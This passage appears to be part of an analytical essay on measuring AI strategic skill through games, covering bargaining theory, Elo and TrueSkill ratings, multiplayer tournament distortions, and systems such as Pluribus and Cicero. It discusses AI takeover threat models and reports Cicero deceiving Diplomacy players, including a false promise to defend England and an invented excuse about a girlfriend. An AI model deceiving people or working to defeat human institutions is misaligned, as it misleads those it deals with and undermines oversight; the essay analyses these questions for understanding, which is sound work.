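Which skill matters more depends on who is defending. An AI facing careless opponents would benefit from finding their habits, which an AI that only played safe might never do. For people guarding against an AI that studies them, low exploitability matters more, since the AI may need only one predictable habit to exploit them.

### Dividing 100 units by majority vote

Three players, A, B and C, have 100 units to divide. A division takes effect if at least two of them vote for it, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. This is close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's naming game, except that the players also bargain over the shares.

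Suppose A and B agree to take 50 each. C would get nothing, so C offers B 60 and keeps 40. A then offers C an even split. C accepts because 50 is more than 40, leaving B with nothing. B can now make A a better offer, and the bargaining can go on forever.

Narahari (2012), in *The Core*, uses a version of this game to prove that, however 100 units are divided, two of the three players can vote for a division that gives them both more. At least one player must have a positive share, so the other two hold less than 100 between them and can both gain by voting themselves the full 100. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group can improve on the *core*, and in this game the core is empty.

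Players may still settle when the core is empty. Narahari points out that a binding agreement may stop them from taking a better offer, and that without binding agreements they may refuse it for fear that the next round of bargaining will leave them worse off than before. Being able to make and judge commitments is therefore as valuable as being able to think of a better offer.

But if A and B trust each other and vote for an even split without listening to C, then C gets nothing, however good a negotiator C is. Any of the three could be left out this way, so none can guarantee more than 0. In a two-player zero-sum game with 100 units at stake, the two sides' guaranteed amounts add up to 100, whereas here the three guaranteed amounts add up to 0, and the division of all 100 units depends on who allies with whom. A player can still calculate a worst case, but the minimax theorem no longer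 makes it a good guide to what a competent player should expect.

Nash equilibrium, the most common alternative, doesn't solve the problem. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing their own strategy alone. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that an equilibrium strategy also gives the best guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game, but that the two concepts differ in other games. Facebook AI illustrated the difficulty with the Lemonade Stand game, in which several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Spacing themselves evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. On a clock face, one of three players might stand at 12, expecting the arrangement 12, 4 and 8, while another stands at 1, expecting 1, 5 and 9. These two would end up next to each other even though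 each had correctly followed an equilibrium.

A player's seat can also matter more than skill. Gersbach and Pachl (2006), in *Cake Division by Majority Decision*, studied a version in which three players make one proposal each in a fixed order, then vote on them. In every equilibrium they found, the first player offers everything to the second, and the second offers everything back to the first. The third player can then share the cake with either of them. A test that always put the same agent in the same seat would partly measure the effect of that seat, so the formula for S includes a weight for each seat.

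A party with far more votes than any other can still get nothing. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a parliament in which four parties with 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats divide $100 million by majority vote. The largest party can agree with the second largest to split the money, with $75 million for itself and $25 million for its partner. But the three smaller parties together hold 55 seats, a majority, so they can instead divide the money among themselves and leave the largest party with nothing.

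Skill in such a game can still show up in a player's average over many games with different partners. If three players are equally skilled and each game ends with two of them splitting 100 units evenly, each player is in the winning pair two-thirds of the time and averages 33⅓ units. A player who got into the winning pair 80% of the time would average 40. But this average also depends on what the other players know. If they recognised the best negotiator and always paired up against it, its average would fall to 0 even though it was as skilled as before.

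### Skill relative to resources

The definitions so far don't distinguish between an agent that wins with a large army and one that wins with a small army. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) raises a similar objection to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives two agents the same score if they choose the same actions, even if one needs vastly more computation.

Dividing an agent's result by the resources it used is a poor way to correct for differences in resources. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested it, and the economist Robin Hanson objected that it made little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive, because doubling the resources need not make a result twice as good. Agents can still be compared by how well they perform with the same resources. By that standard, human engineers are better designers than natural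 selection, since they would have produced far better results with billions of years of experiments. But such comparisons only rank agents, and don't measure how much better one is than another.

A contest offers a more precise measure. We can define an agent's skill relative to resources as the smallest share of the total with which it wins half the time. Suppose two sides in a war game divide 100 units of troops and supplies. If the sides are equally skilled and the game is otherwise fair, each needs 50 units to win half the time. An agent that needs only 20 can make up for a disadvantage of four to one against that opponent. An agent that needs 70 is the weaker player, even if it wins every game in which it starts with 90. Handicap matches in chess and Go use the same idea.

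The number separates skill from the power an agent already has, but it applies only to a particular game, opponent and kind of resource. An agent that can win with a fifth of the troops may not be able to win with a fifth of the money or thinking time. The measure also works badly if more resources don't steadily improve the chance of winning. When three players hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two have a majority, so the 2% is worth as much as either 49%. In a contest with three equal players and one winner, each wins a third of the time, so a fair comparison would use a third as the standard instead of a half.

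### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

An observer who knows that one player is more skilled can predict the winner without being able to predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to foresee either man's moves, and would guess the same move for both in any given position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end, which the result can prove wrong.

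The idea goes back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about minds greater than human. When he tried, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that if you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of a stronger player's moves, at least without the time to work through the stronger player's calculations.

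Someone can know the result without knowing the steps. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this by comparing playing Deep Blue with playing an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to choose each option, and RandomBlue picks at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both programs. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that it found something you missed, and expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder, and you should expect to win sooner. You know that Deep Blue chose the move because it helps to win, and your list of probabilities doesn't include this information.

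In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you are confident of arriving because you know that your friend wants to get you there, plans well enough and knows the roads. One commenter compared this to predicting the temperature of a room with a thermostat without knowing when the heating will switch on, and added that we can predict Kasparov's victories because his record shows that he beats ordinary masters. Predicting that an agent will reach a goal therefore requires evidence that it can reach that particular goal under those conditions, not just a general impression that it is intelligent.

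Even a much stronger player will not always win. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for very simple, closed games, where the weaker player may already know the best strategy. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned perfect play will draw against even the best opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best player in the world will average 0 against an opponent who chooses each shape at random a third of the time. In the majority vote, the most skilled of the three players gets nothing if the other two stay together. In a war game, a player who needs 20% of the resources to win half the time should expect to lose with 5%.

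The inference answers a common objection to the idea of an AI takeover, that nobody can describe in detail how the AI would win. A beginner can't describe how Kasparov will win either, but can still predict that he will. But Kasparov starts with the same pieces as his opponent, faces one person at a time, and has a long record at chess. To predict in the same way that an AI would defeat governments and companies, one would need evidence of its skill against opponents like these, and reason to think this skill would outweigh their resources and ability to unite.

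## How are contests between agents scored, and when does the score mislead?

A rating system reduces a record like Kasparov's to a single number. The best known is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess in 1959. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that researchers still use it widely, including to compare language models.

### Elo and TrueSkill

If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, the predicted probability that A wins is

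P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When A is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 0.1 and the prediction is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and equal ratings give 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change it.

After each match, both players' ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − prediction)

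Elo scores a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and its step size, K, is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a favourite who is 400 points ahead gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a defeat, so ten wins make up for one defeat. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that the ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins matches the actual total.

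Elo only covers matches between two players. To use it for a seven-player game, a tester has to break the result into 21 duels and credit each player with a win over everyone who finished lower. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, describe a system built at Microsoft for online gaming that handles any number of players and teams directly:

1. The system stores two numbers for each player, an estimate of skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A newcomer starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3.
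2. It assumes that a player's performance varies at random around their skill, that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and that teams finish in order of performance.
3. After each game, it moves the estimates towards values that would make the finishing order more likely. Surprising results cause larger changes, and so do uncertain estimates.

The public rating is the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so newcomers start at 0. A player with an estimate of 30 and an uncertainty of 2 is rated 24, and ranks above a player with an estimate of 32 and an uncertainty of 5, who is rated 17.

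Herbrich and colleagues tested both systems on thousands of games of Halo 2. In games where eight players all fought each other, TrueSkill put 30.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 32.1% for Elo. In games of four against four, TrueSkill's error was slightly higher than Elo's, and it was worse at finding evenly matched games. Most of those games were capture-the-flag, and the researchers suspect that TrueSkill models it poorly by adding up individual performances. TrueSkill also relies on the teams set at the start of a game, so if two players in a free-for-all secretly help each other, both their skill estimates rise.

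### Agents that beat each other in a circle

A single skill number cannot describe agents that beat each other in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. Suppose A wins 80% of its matches against B, B wins 80% against C, and C wins 80% against A. Each agent wins half its matches overall, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. In fact, the stronger agent in each pair wins as often as Elo would predict for a player rated 241 points above its opponent.

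The ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of B, and every pair plays equally often. A now has two opponents it usually beats and wins 60% overall, while C has two it usually loses to and wins 40%. A's rating settles about 53 points above B's and C's about 53 points below. Elo predicts from this 106-point gap that A will beat C 65% of the time, but A loses 80% of their matches. A developer who enters several versions of one model in a tournament could cause this error by accident.

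Balduzzi and colleagues examined a real cycle among three Go programs, in which each program tended to beat one of the others and lose to the other. The programs were Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network, which judges positions, and the other using a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with style numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
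| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension of Elo that gives each program a rating and two numbers describing its style, which work like coordinates on a map. A program gets a bonus against opponents clockwise from it and a penalty against those anticlockwise from it, so rock, paper and scissors can sit at the corners of a triangle and each have an advantage over the next.

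Elo can fail even when agents don't beat each other in a circle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove this for some elementary games in *On the Limitations of Elo*. Elo fails in these cases because it adds up rating gaps. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, the gaps total 49 points, which implies that A beats C 57% of the time. The true figure could be 90% if A has a style that C cannot handle.

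In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied nine two-player zero-sum games and found that circles are most common among players of middling skill and become rarer towards the top and the bottom. Plotted with skill as height and the amount of circularity as width, the results look like a spinning top. They explain that middling players have many different styles, each of which some other style can exploit, whereas results among the strongest players depend mostly on skill. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in Chinese chess, where circles were most common among strategies with average win rates between 40% and 60%.

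Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Their proof constructs strategies that signal to each other through their early moves, before either has lost the chance to win, and then play out whatever result the circle requires. People would hardly ever play like this, so the measured pattern is the better guide for testing. That pattern suggests that a single score is fairly safe for comparing a game's champions, but riskier for ranking AI models of middling skill. All nine games have two players, so the finding does not cover contests in which alliances form.

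### Nash averaging, α-Rank and voting

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to stop copies of an agent from distorting a ranking. The method first converts each win rate to log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses, so 80% becomes +1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. It then considers a game in which two managers each pick an agent to play for them, without knowing the other's pick. The managers may pick at random. The method finds the Nash equilibrium of this game, or the one that spreads the picks most evenly if there are several. An agent's score is its average log-odds against an opponent drawn from that equilibrium.

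In the 80% circle, the managers pick each agent a third of the time, and all three agents score 0. If someone adds a copy of B, the managers pick B and its copy a sixth of the time each, and every score stays at 0. The tie is correct because no agent is better than the others, but predicting a particular match still requires the full table of results.

The method can discard most of the evidence. If one agent beats each of the others more often than not, both managers always pick it, and the others' scores depend only on their results against it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the method to eight programs that had played 54 Atari video games. One manager picked the program and the other picked the game. Only four games counted towards the ranking, and adding a human player and a program that moved at random replaced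 three of those four.

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that Nash averaging is for two-player zero-sum games, whereas α-Rank also covers games with many players and mixed motives. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) scores agents using a model borrowed from evolution. In a population whose members all play like B, for example, one member switches to playing like A. Members compare results and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the new strategy either takes over or dies out before another one appears. An agent's score is the long-run share of time that the population plays like it. In the 80% circle, A tends to replace B, C tends to replace A and B tends to replace C, so each scores a third.

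If a game has several different roles, α-Rank uses one population for each role and tracks the combinations of agents. It is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium in such games, but a tester needs results for every combination, and the number of combinations grows fast. With ten agents and seven roles, there are ten million.

Lanctot and colleagues treat scoring as an election. Each game is a ballot that ranks its players by where they finished, and a voting rule combines the ballots. Under Copeland's rule, an agent earns credit for each rival it finishes ahead of more often than behind. Another rule, *maximal lotteries*, uses the margins of these pairwise votes as the payoffs in a game like the managers' game, so equally matched agents that beat one another in a circle share first place. Removing the winners and repeating the calculation produces a full ranking in layers.

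Voting uses only the order of finish, so a tester can combine a market game scored in dollars with a war game scored in territory, but a narrow win counts as much as a crushing one. The choice of voting rule also matters, because no rule has every desirable property. Lanctot and colleagues point out that no rule without a random element can guarantee both that an agent which beats every rival head to head comes first, and that an agent which wins in two separate sets of games also wins when the sets are combined.

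Researchers tested several ranking rules on 31,049 online games of Diplomacy between people. In this board game, seven players compete for territory by negotiating and by forming and breaking alliances. The researchers computed rankings from about 28,000 games and used them to predict the order of finish in the other 3,000, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors and clearly beat Elo, but the Borda count did clearly worse than Elo. However, adding copies of an agent can change the ranking Copeland's rule produces, and the comparison left out the three rules in the study that are immune to this problem. Copeland's rule may therefore be a poor choice for a tournament with many near-identical models, even though it best predicted games between people.

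### Distortions in games of many players

In a seven-player game with one winner, an average player wins one game in seven, or about 14%. A win rate of 28% would be poor in a two-player game but is twice the average here. If one model occupies two of the seven seats, the win rate it would get by chance also doubles.

Roles, like seats, can be unequal. In Secret Mafia, one of the games in the MINDGAMES arena, a hidden team tries to eliminate the other players, and *MINDGAMES* reports that models consistently win more often when they are on that team. Suppose the hidden team wins 60% of games. Over 50 games, an average player can expect to win 52% if it is on the hidden team in 30 of them, but only 44% if it is on that team in 10. Testers can rotate the seats or report results separately for each role. But rotation alone does not remove every effect of position, since a player may do better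 when sitting next to a weak neighbour.

A player who can no longer win may still decide who does, which board gamers call *kingmaking*. Suppose two leaders are level and a third player has only enough troops to ruin one of them. If the third player chooses at random, the result is little evidence of which leader is more skilled. But the result does reflect skill if the third player is taking revenge for a broken promise, because keeping a beaten rival's goodwill is part of strategy. The scoring rule affects how often kingmaking happens. In the arena's three-player prisoner's dilemma, the top scorer gets +1 and everyone else −1, so a player who is far behind loses nothing by helping either rival. Points for second place would give that player something to protect, but would also reward agents for settling for second.

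Copies of one model can also favour each other, because they recognise a familiar style or because they happen to reason alike. In the majority vote over 100 units, where equally skilled players average 33⅓, two copies that always vote together for an even split get 50 each. The model then appears skilled at building coalitions, but it would lose this advantage in a game with only one copy. A tester can check for this by comparing the model's results in games with and without other copies of it.

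### How many games are enough?

Chance also affects the score. If games are independent, the standard error of a win rate p over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a 50% win rate over 50 games, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. That range extends about 100 Elo points in each direction.

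| Games | Margin at a 50% win rate | Margin at a win rate of one in seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±13 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. In a seven-player game, a model that wins 11 of 50 games has won about 50% more than expected by chance, but this is still within the margin of error for an average player. Comparing two models is harder because both results are uncertain. If each has played 50 separate games and won about half, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 20 percentage points. Playing more games reduces only the effect of luck, so it won't remove the advantage of a model that always has the best seat.

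### The MINDGAMES competition

These problems combine in the MINDGAMES arena, whose competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference drew 944 agents from 76 teams, who played 29,571 games. The games included Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields, and a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which players talk and then privately choose whether to cooperate with each of the others. They also included Codenames, in which two teams of two compete and one player on each team gives one-word clues to the other, and Secret Mafia, which has six players. Developers could not change their agents during the final stage.

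| Game | Players | Games in the final stage | Share with at least one rule error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | 1,491 | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1,012 | 0% |
| Codenames | 4 | 879 | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | 882 | 50.3% |

The 0% for the prisoner's dilemma is partly artificial, because the software replaced any invalid move with cooperation. In Codenames, one illegal clue ended the game. In Secret Mafia, some errors were harmless, but a second invalid move in a row could remove a player or end the game.

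An agent could therefore climb the rankings because its opponents kept making errors. The top agent in the small-model division of Secret Mafia made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made them in 129, and 61 of its games ended because an opponent forfeited. Secret Mafia games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve in a normal game, so agents had little time to deceive anyone or work out who was lying. The organisers conclude that such leaderboards "do not measure a single stable construct". They consider the rankings in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma reasonably good evidence of strategic skill, and those in Codenames weaker evidence because of the illegal clues. In Secret Mafia, an agent's ranking can depend most on surviving other agents' errors.

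One possible rule of thumb for other arenas is that a high rank is better evidence of robustness than of strategy if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that end early typically finish before half their normal length.

The choice of score mattered too. In Secret Mafia, small models had positive TrueSkill ratings although their total rewards were close to zero, while models without a size limit earned more reward but had lower ratings. The two divisions also faced different pools of opponents, so the organisers warn against comparing ratings between them. The final stage required only 50 games per agent in Secret Mafia and 30 in each of the other games. For an agent that wins half its games, the margin of error on its win rate is about 14 percentage points after 50 games and 18 after 30.

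### Scoring how a model wins

A tester might also want to distinguish an easy win from a narrow one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, built this into the rating for STAR, a war game in which two language models command identical armies on a map they can only partly see. They multiply each Elo change by

M = 1 + α × U + β × T

U is the share of units that survived, and T is the share of the maximum game time left when the game ended. The tester chooses the weights α and β. A quick win with few losses therefore moves the ratings more than a long win with heavy losses.

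An Elo rating no longer predicts who will win if each update is multiplied by a factor M that varies between matches. Suppose two models each win half their matches against each other, but M is 1.5 when the first wins and 1.2 when the second wins. The first model's rating rises until it is about 39 points ahead, a gap that in ordinary Elo would mean a 56% win rate.

Li and colleagues ranked fourteen models in a version of STAR with unlimited thinking time. The leader, Kimi-K2-Thinking, had 1,149 points under ordinary Elo and 1,206 under the weighted rating, while the lowest-ranked model fell from 859 to 791. Both ratings put the models in the same order, but every model more than 40 points from the average of 1,000 was about 1.4 to 1.6 times as far from that average under the weighted rating. Li and colleagues take such differences as evidence that strong models win decisively and weak models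 win at great cost. But M is never below 1, so it makes rating changes larger for everyone, and in a short tournament larger changes would spread the ratings out even if all the models won in the same style. Publishing the survival and time figures separately would give better evidence of how each model wins.

Few losses and a fast finish are also not always signs of good strategy. A commander may sacrifice half an army to save a capital, or wait for a rival's supplies to run out. If survivors have no value after the game, a model that lowers its chance of winning to protect them is playing worse.

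The time limit had a much larger effect than the weighting. Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its matches in the turn-based version, but only 21% in a real-time version, where the game continued while the models were thinking. That placed it second to last of eighteen models. The set of opponents was different, but Li and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slow responses. A faster computer could therefore raise a model's rating without any change to the model.

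## What have specialised game-playing systems shown?

Programs built for a single game have beaten top players at chess, Go, poker and Stratego, and have matched strong ones at Diplomacy. Chess and Go have an intelligent opponent but few other features of real conflicts. Poker adds hidden cards and, at a full table, several rivals. Diplomacy adds negotiation and alliances, and in Stratego almost everything about the enemy's army is secret.

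### Search and self-play in chess and Go

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead through its own possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. A formula called an evaluation function then estimates how good each resulting position is. The program assumes that both sides will play their best moves, and chooses the move that leads to the best position it can force. Deep Blue used this method, running on 480 custom-designed chips, to beat Kasparov in 1997, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019).

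Go has far too many continuations for search alone to be enough. AlphaGo therefore used trained networks to suggest which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. It beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, a result that Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* lists among machines' victories over people. AlphaZero then learned entirely by self-play, without using human games.

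Self-play suits these games because they are zero-sum and have two players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that if such a game favours neither side, certain self-play methods will, with enough computing power, arrive at a strategy that nobody can beat on average. Unlike a general, a program playing chess or Go can also see everything its opponent has and practise for millions of games before one that counts.

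Looking ahead also goes wrong when players can hide information. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses a shape in secret and the second then replies. Suppose the first player is a program that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will play each shape a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors are then all worth 0, so the program may as well play rock every time, and a real opponent will soon switch to paper. The method fails because the value of rock depends on how often the program plays it, whereas the value of a chess position doesn't depend on how the program would have played elsewhere.

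### Regret matching, from rock-paper-scissors to poker

Poker programs deal with this by learning how often to take each action. A simple method is *regret matching*. After every round, the player works out how much better or worse each action would have done than the one actually chosen, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. In the next round,

probability of an action = its regret / sum of all the regrets

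where negative regrets count as 0. (If no regret is positive, the player chooses at random.) Here are four rounds of rock-paper-scissors from one player's side, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Regrets afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) | Next probabilities (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, ⅓, ⅔ |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | ⅙, ½, ⅓ |
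| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 3, 3, 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 3, 1, 2 | ½, ⅙, ⅓ |

In the first round the player loses a point. Paper would have drawn, scoring 1 point more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 more. In the fourth round the player wins, and paper would have lost, so the regret for paper falls by 2. Against someone who always played paper, the player would soon choose only scissors. When two players use the method, their probabilities keep changing, as they do in the table, but each player's average over all the rounds approaches the equal mixture, which has an exploitability of 0.

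A hand of poker is a chain of decisions, so poker programs use an extension called *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which keeps separate regrets for each situation a player could be in. The program plays a hand against itself, then goes back over every decision one player made. For each action that player passed up, it simulates how the rest of the hand would have gone and updates the regrets. It can do this because it controls every player. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, used a variant of this method.

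### Pluribus in six-player poker (2019)

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. It first computed a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against itself. To keep this manageable, it treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time, although the rules allow any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

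During play, Pluribus refined the rough strategy by looking ahead, with two changes that address the rock-paper-scissors problem:

1. It assumed that each player still in the hand could choose among four ways of continuing beyond the point where the search stopped: the rough strategy itself, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. An unbalanced plan therefore looked bad in the search, because some opponent could switch to a continuation that punished it.
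2. It worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding, and only then acted on the hand it had, so that its bets would not give away its cards.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats against professionals who had each won over $1 million at poker. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played five people, drawn each day from a pool of thirteen, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The professionals had fixed aliases so that they could study one another's habits, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who was in which seat, so they could not deliberately collude against the human.

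| Format | Hands | Big blinds won per 1,000 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five people | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one person | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game. Brown and Sandholm call 48 big blinds per 1,000 hands a very high win rate among professionals. These figures include a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. Even so, the usual 95% margin of error on the first result is 49 big blinds, so its range just includes zero. The result does pass the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm chose. The range for the second result excludes zero. Pluribus's winnings were also fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals did not find a weakness they could exploit.

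The theory did not guarantee this. With more than two players, the method need not reach a Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium would not ensure a good result anyway, as the Lemonade Stand game showed. In every finite game, the method guarantees only that, over a long period of training, the program does as well on average as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same play. This guarantee does not extend to opponents the program did not meet in training. Brown and Sandholm dropped the search for a theoretical target and aimed to beat people.

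Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Pluribus's approach may have worked because poker offers players few opportunities to cooperate. The rules forbid players to help each other, and as players fold, a hand often comes down to two people with opposite interests. Pluribus is therefore good evidence that a program can handle bluffing and hidden information against several rivals, but poor evidence about contests in which two of the rivals can agree to attack the third.

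### Cicero in Diplomacy (2022)

Diplomacy has such agreements in every game. Its seven players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once, and no promise is binding. A player's unit can support another player's attack, so most gains need another player's help.

Self-play alone fails here. Bakhtin and colleagues had earlier trained a program that was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but a program trained in the same way did badly at a table with several people, even in games without talking. It had learned habits that suited copies of itself and that human allies did not share. Their next system, Cicero, which they built at Meta, therefore had to predict how people play and talk to them in ordinary English. It tied language to planned moves in four steps:

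1. **Predicting the other players.** Cicero estimated what each player would do from the board and from their conversation with it.
2. **Choosing a plan.** It picked its own moves as the best reply to those predictions. For the player it was writing to, it picked the moves that would help Cicero most, out of those that player might plausibly make.
3. **Writing a message.** A language model trained on 40,408 human games with dialogue wrote a message to fit this pair of plans. If Cicero planned to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, it might ask for that support.
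4. **Discarding bad messages.** Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much to an enemy.

Cicero repeated these steps whenever it sent or received a message. Experts judged unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found that 93% of Cicero's fitted the plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

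The predictions in the first step had to balance what people usually do against what would benefit them. In simplified form, the probability of a move a is

P(a) ∝ h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is how often people make the move in that situation, Q(a) is how much it gains the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction sticks to human habit. Suppose people retreat 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but attacking is worth one unit more. With λ at 10, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%, close to the human rate. With λ at 1 it is 40%, and with λ at 0.25 it is 93%. This also gave Cicero some protection against lies. If a neighbour promised to retreat but would gain a great deal by attacking, the prediction leaned towards the attack.

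Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short negotiation periods, of only five minutes, helped to hide Cicero's mistakes.

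### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Park, Goldstein and colleagues read the game transcripts and disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023). In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. In another case, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

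Part of the disagreement comes from how Meta trained Cicero, which made each message match the moves Cicero planned for the current turn when it wrote the message. When Cicero later chose its moves, it gave only a small bonus to those that fitted the conversation, so it could break a promise if it found a better move. A message could also be accurate about the current turn and still mislead an ally about the next one. Cicero deceived people under the definition used by Park and colleagues, who count a pattern of creating false beliefs as deception when it serves some goal other than truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions of its own.

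Deception may not explain why Cicero won. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen new games in which people played against Cicero and marked the messages they thought were lies. Cicero won nearly every game, including those against top players, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell which player it was.

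They also had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with three copies able to send messages and four silent. The best form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), with a 95% range from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Copies of one program may have little to tell each other, so talking may still have helped Cicero in games with people. But together with the human games, these results suggest that Cicero won mainly by predicting and planning moves. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves noted that Cicero considered only how its messages would affect the current turn's moves, not how they would affect a relationship over the whole game.

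Cicero is evidence that a program can use promises and alliances well enough to beat good players, but only weak evidence that a program can win people over, which is the skill an AI recruiting human allies against a government would need most. Cicero was also trained on records of more than 40,000 games with dialogue, and nobody has a comparable record of attempts to take control of a company.

### Ataraxos in Stratego

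In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Pieces reveal their ranks only when they fight. In Texas hold'em there are 1,326 possible hands, so Pluribus could work out what it would do with each one. Stratego has over 10^33 possible arrangements, too many for a program to do the same.

DeepMind's DeepNash was the best earlier attempt at Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached the level of human experts without search. It won 42 of 50 games on a website, but few top players still used the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

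Ataraxos was clearly better than the best humans. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe three parts:

- **Self-play.** One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, starting from nothing and playing 163 million games against themselves. In games with hidden information, such training tends to go round in circles, as when a learner shifts from rock to paper to scissors and back. Sokota and colleagues damped this by pulling the networks towards random play. They began with a strong pull and large changes to the strategy, and reduced both as training went on.
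- **Guessing the hidden pieces.** A third network learned to guess the opponent's pieces from what a player can see. The self-play games supplied the right answers.
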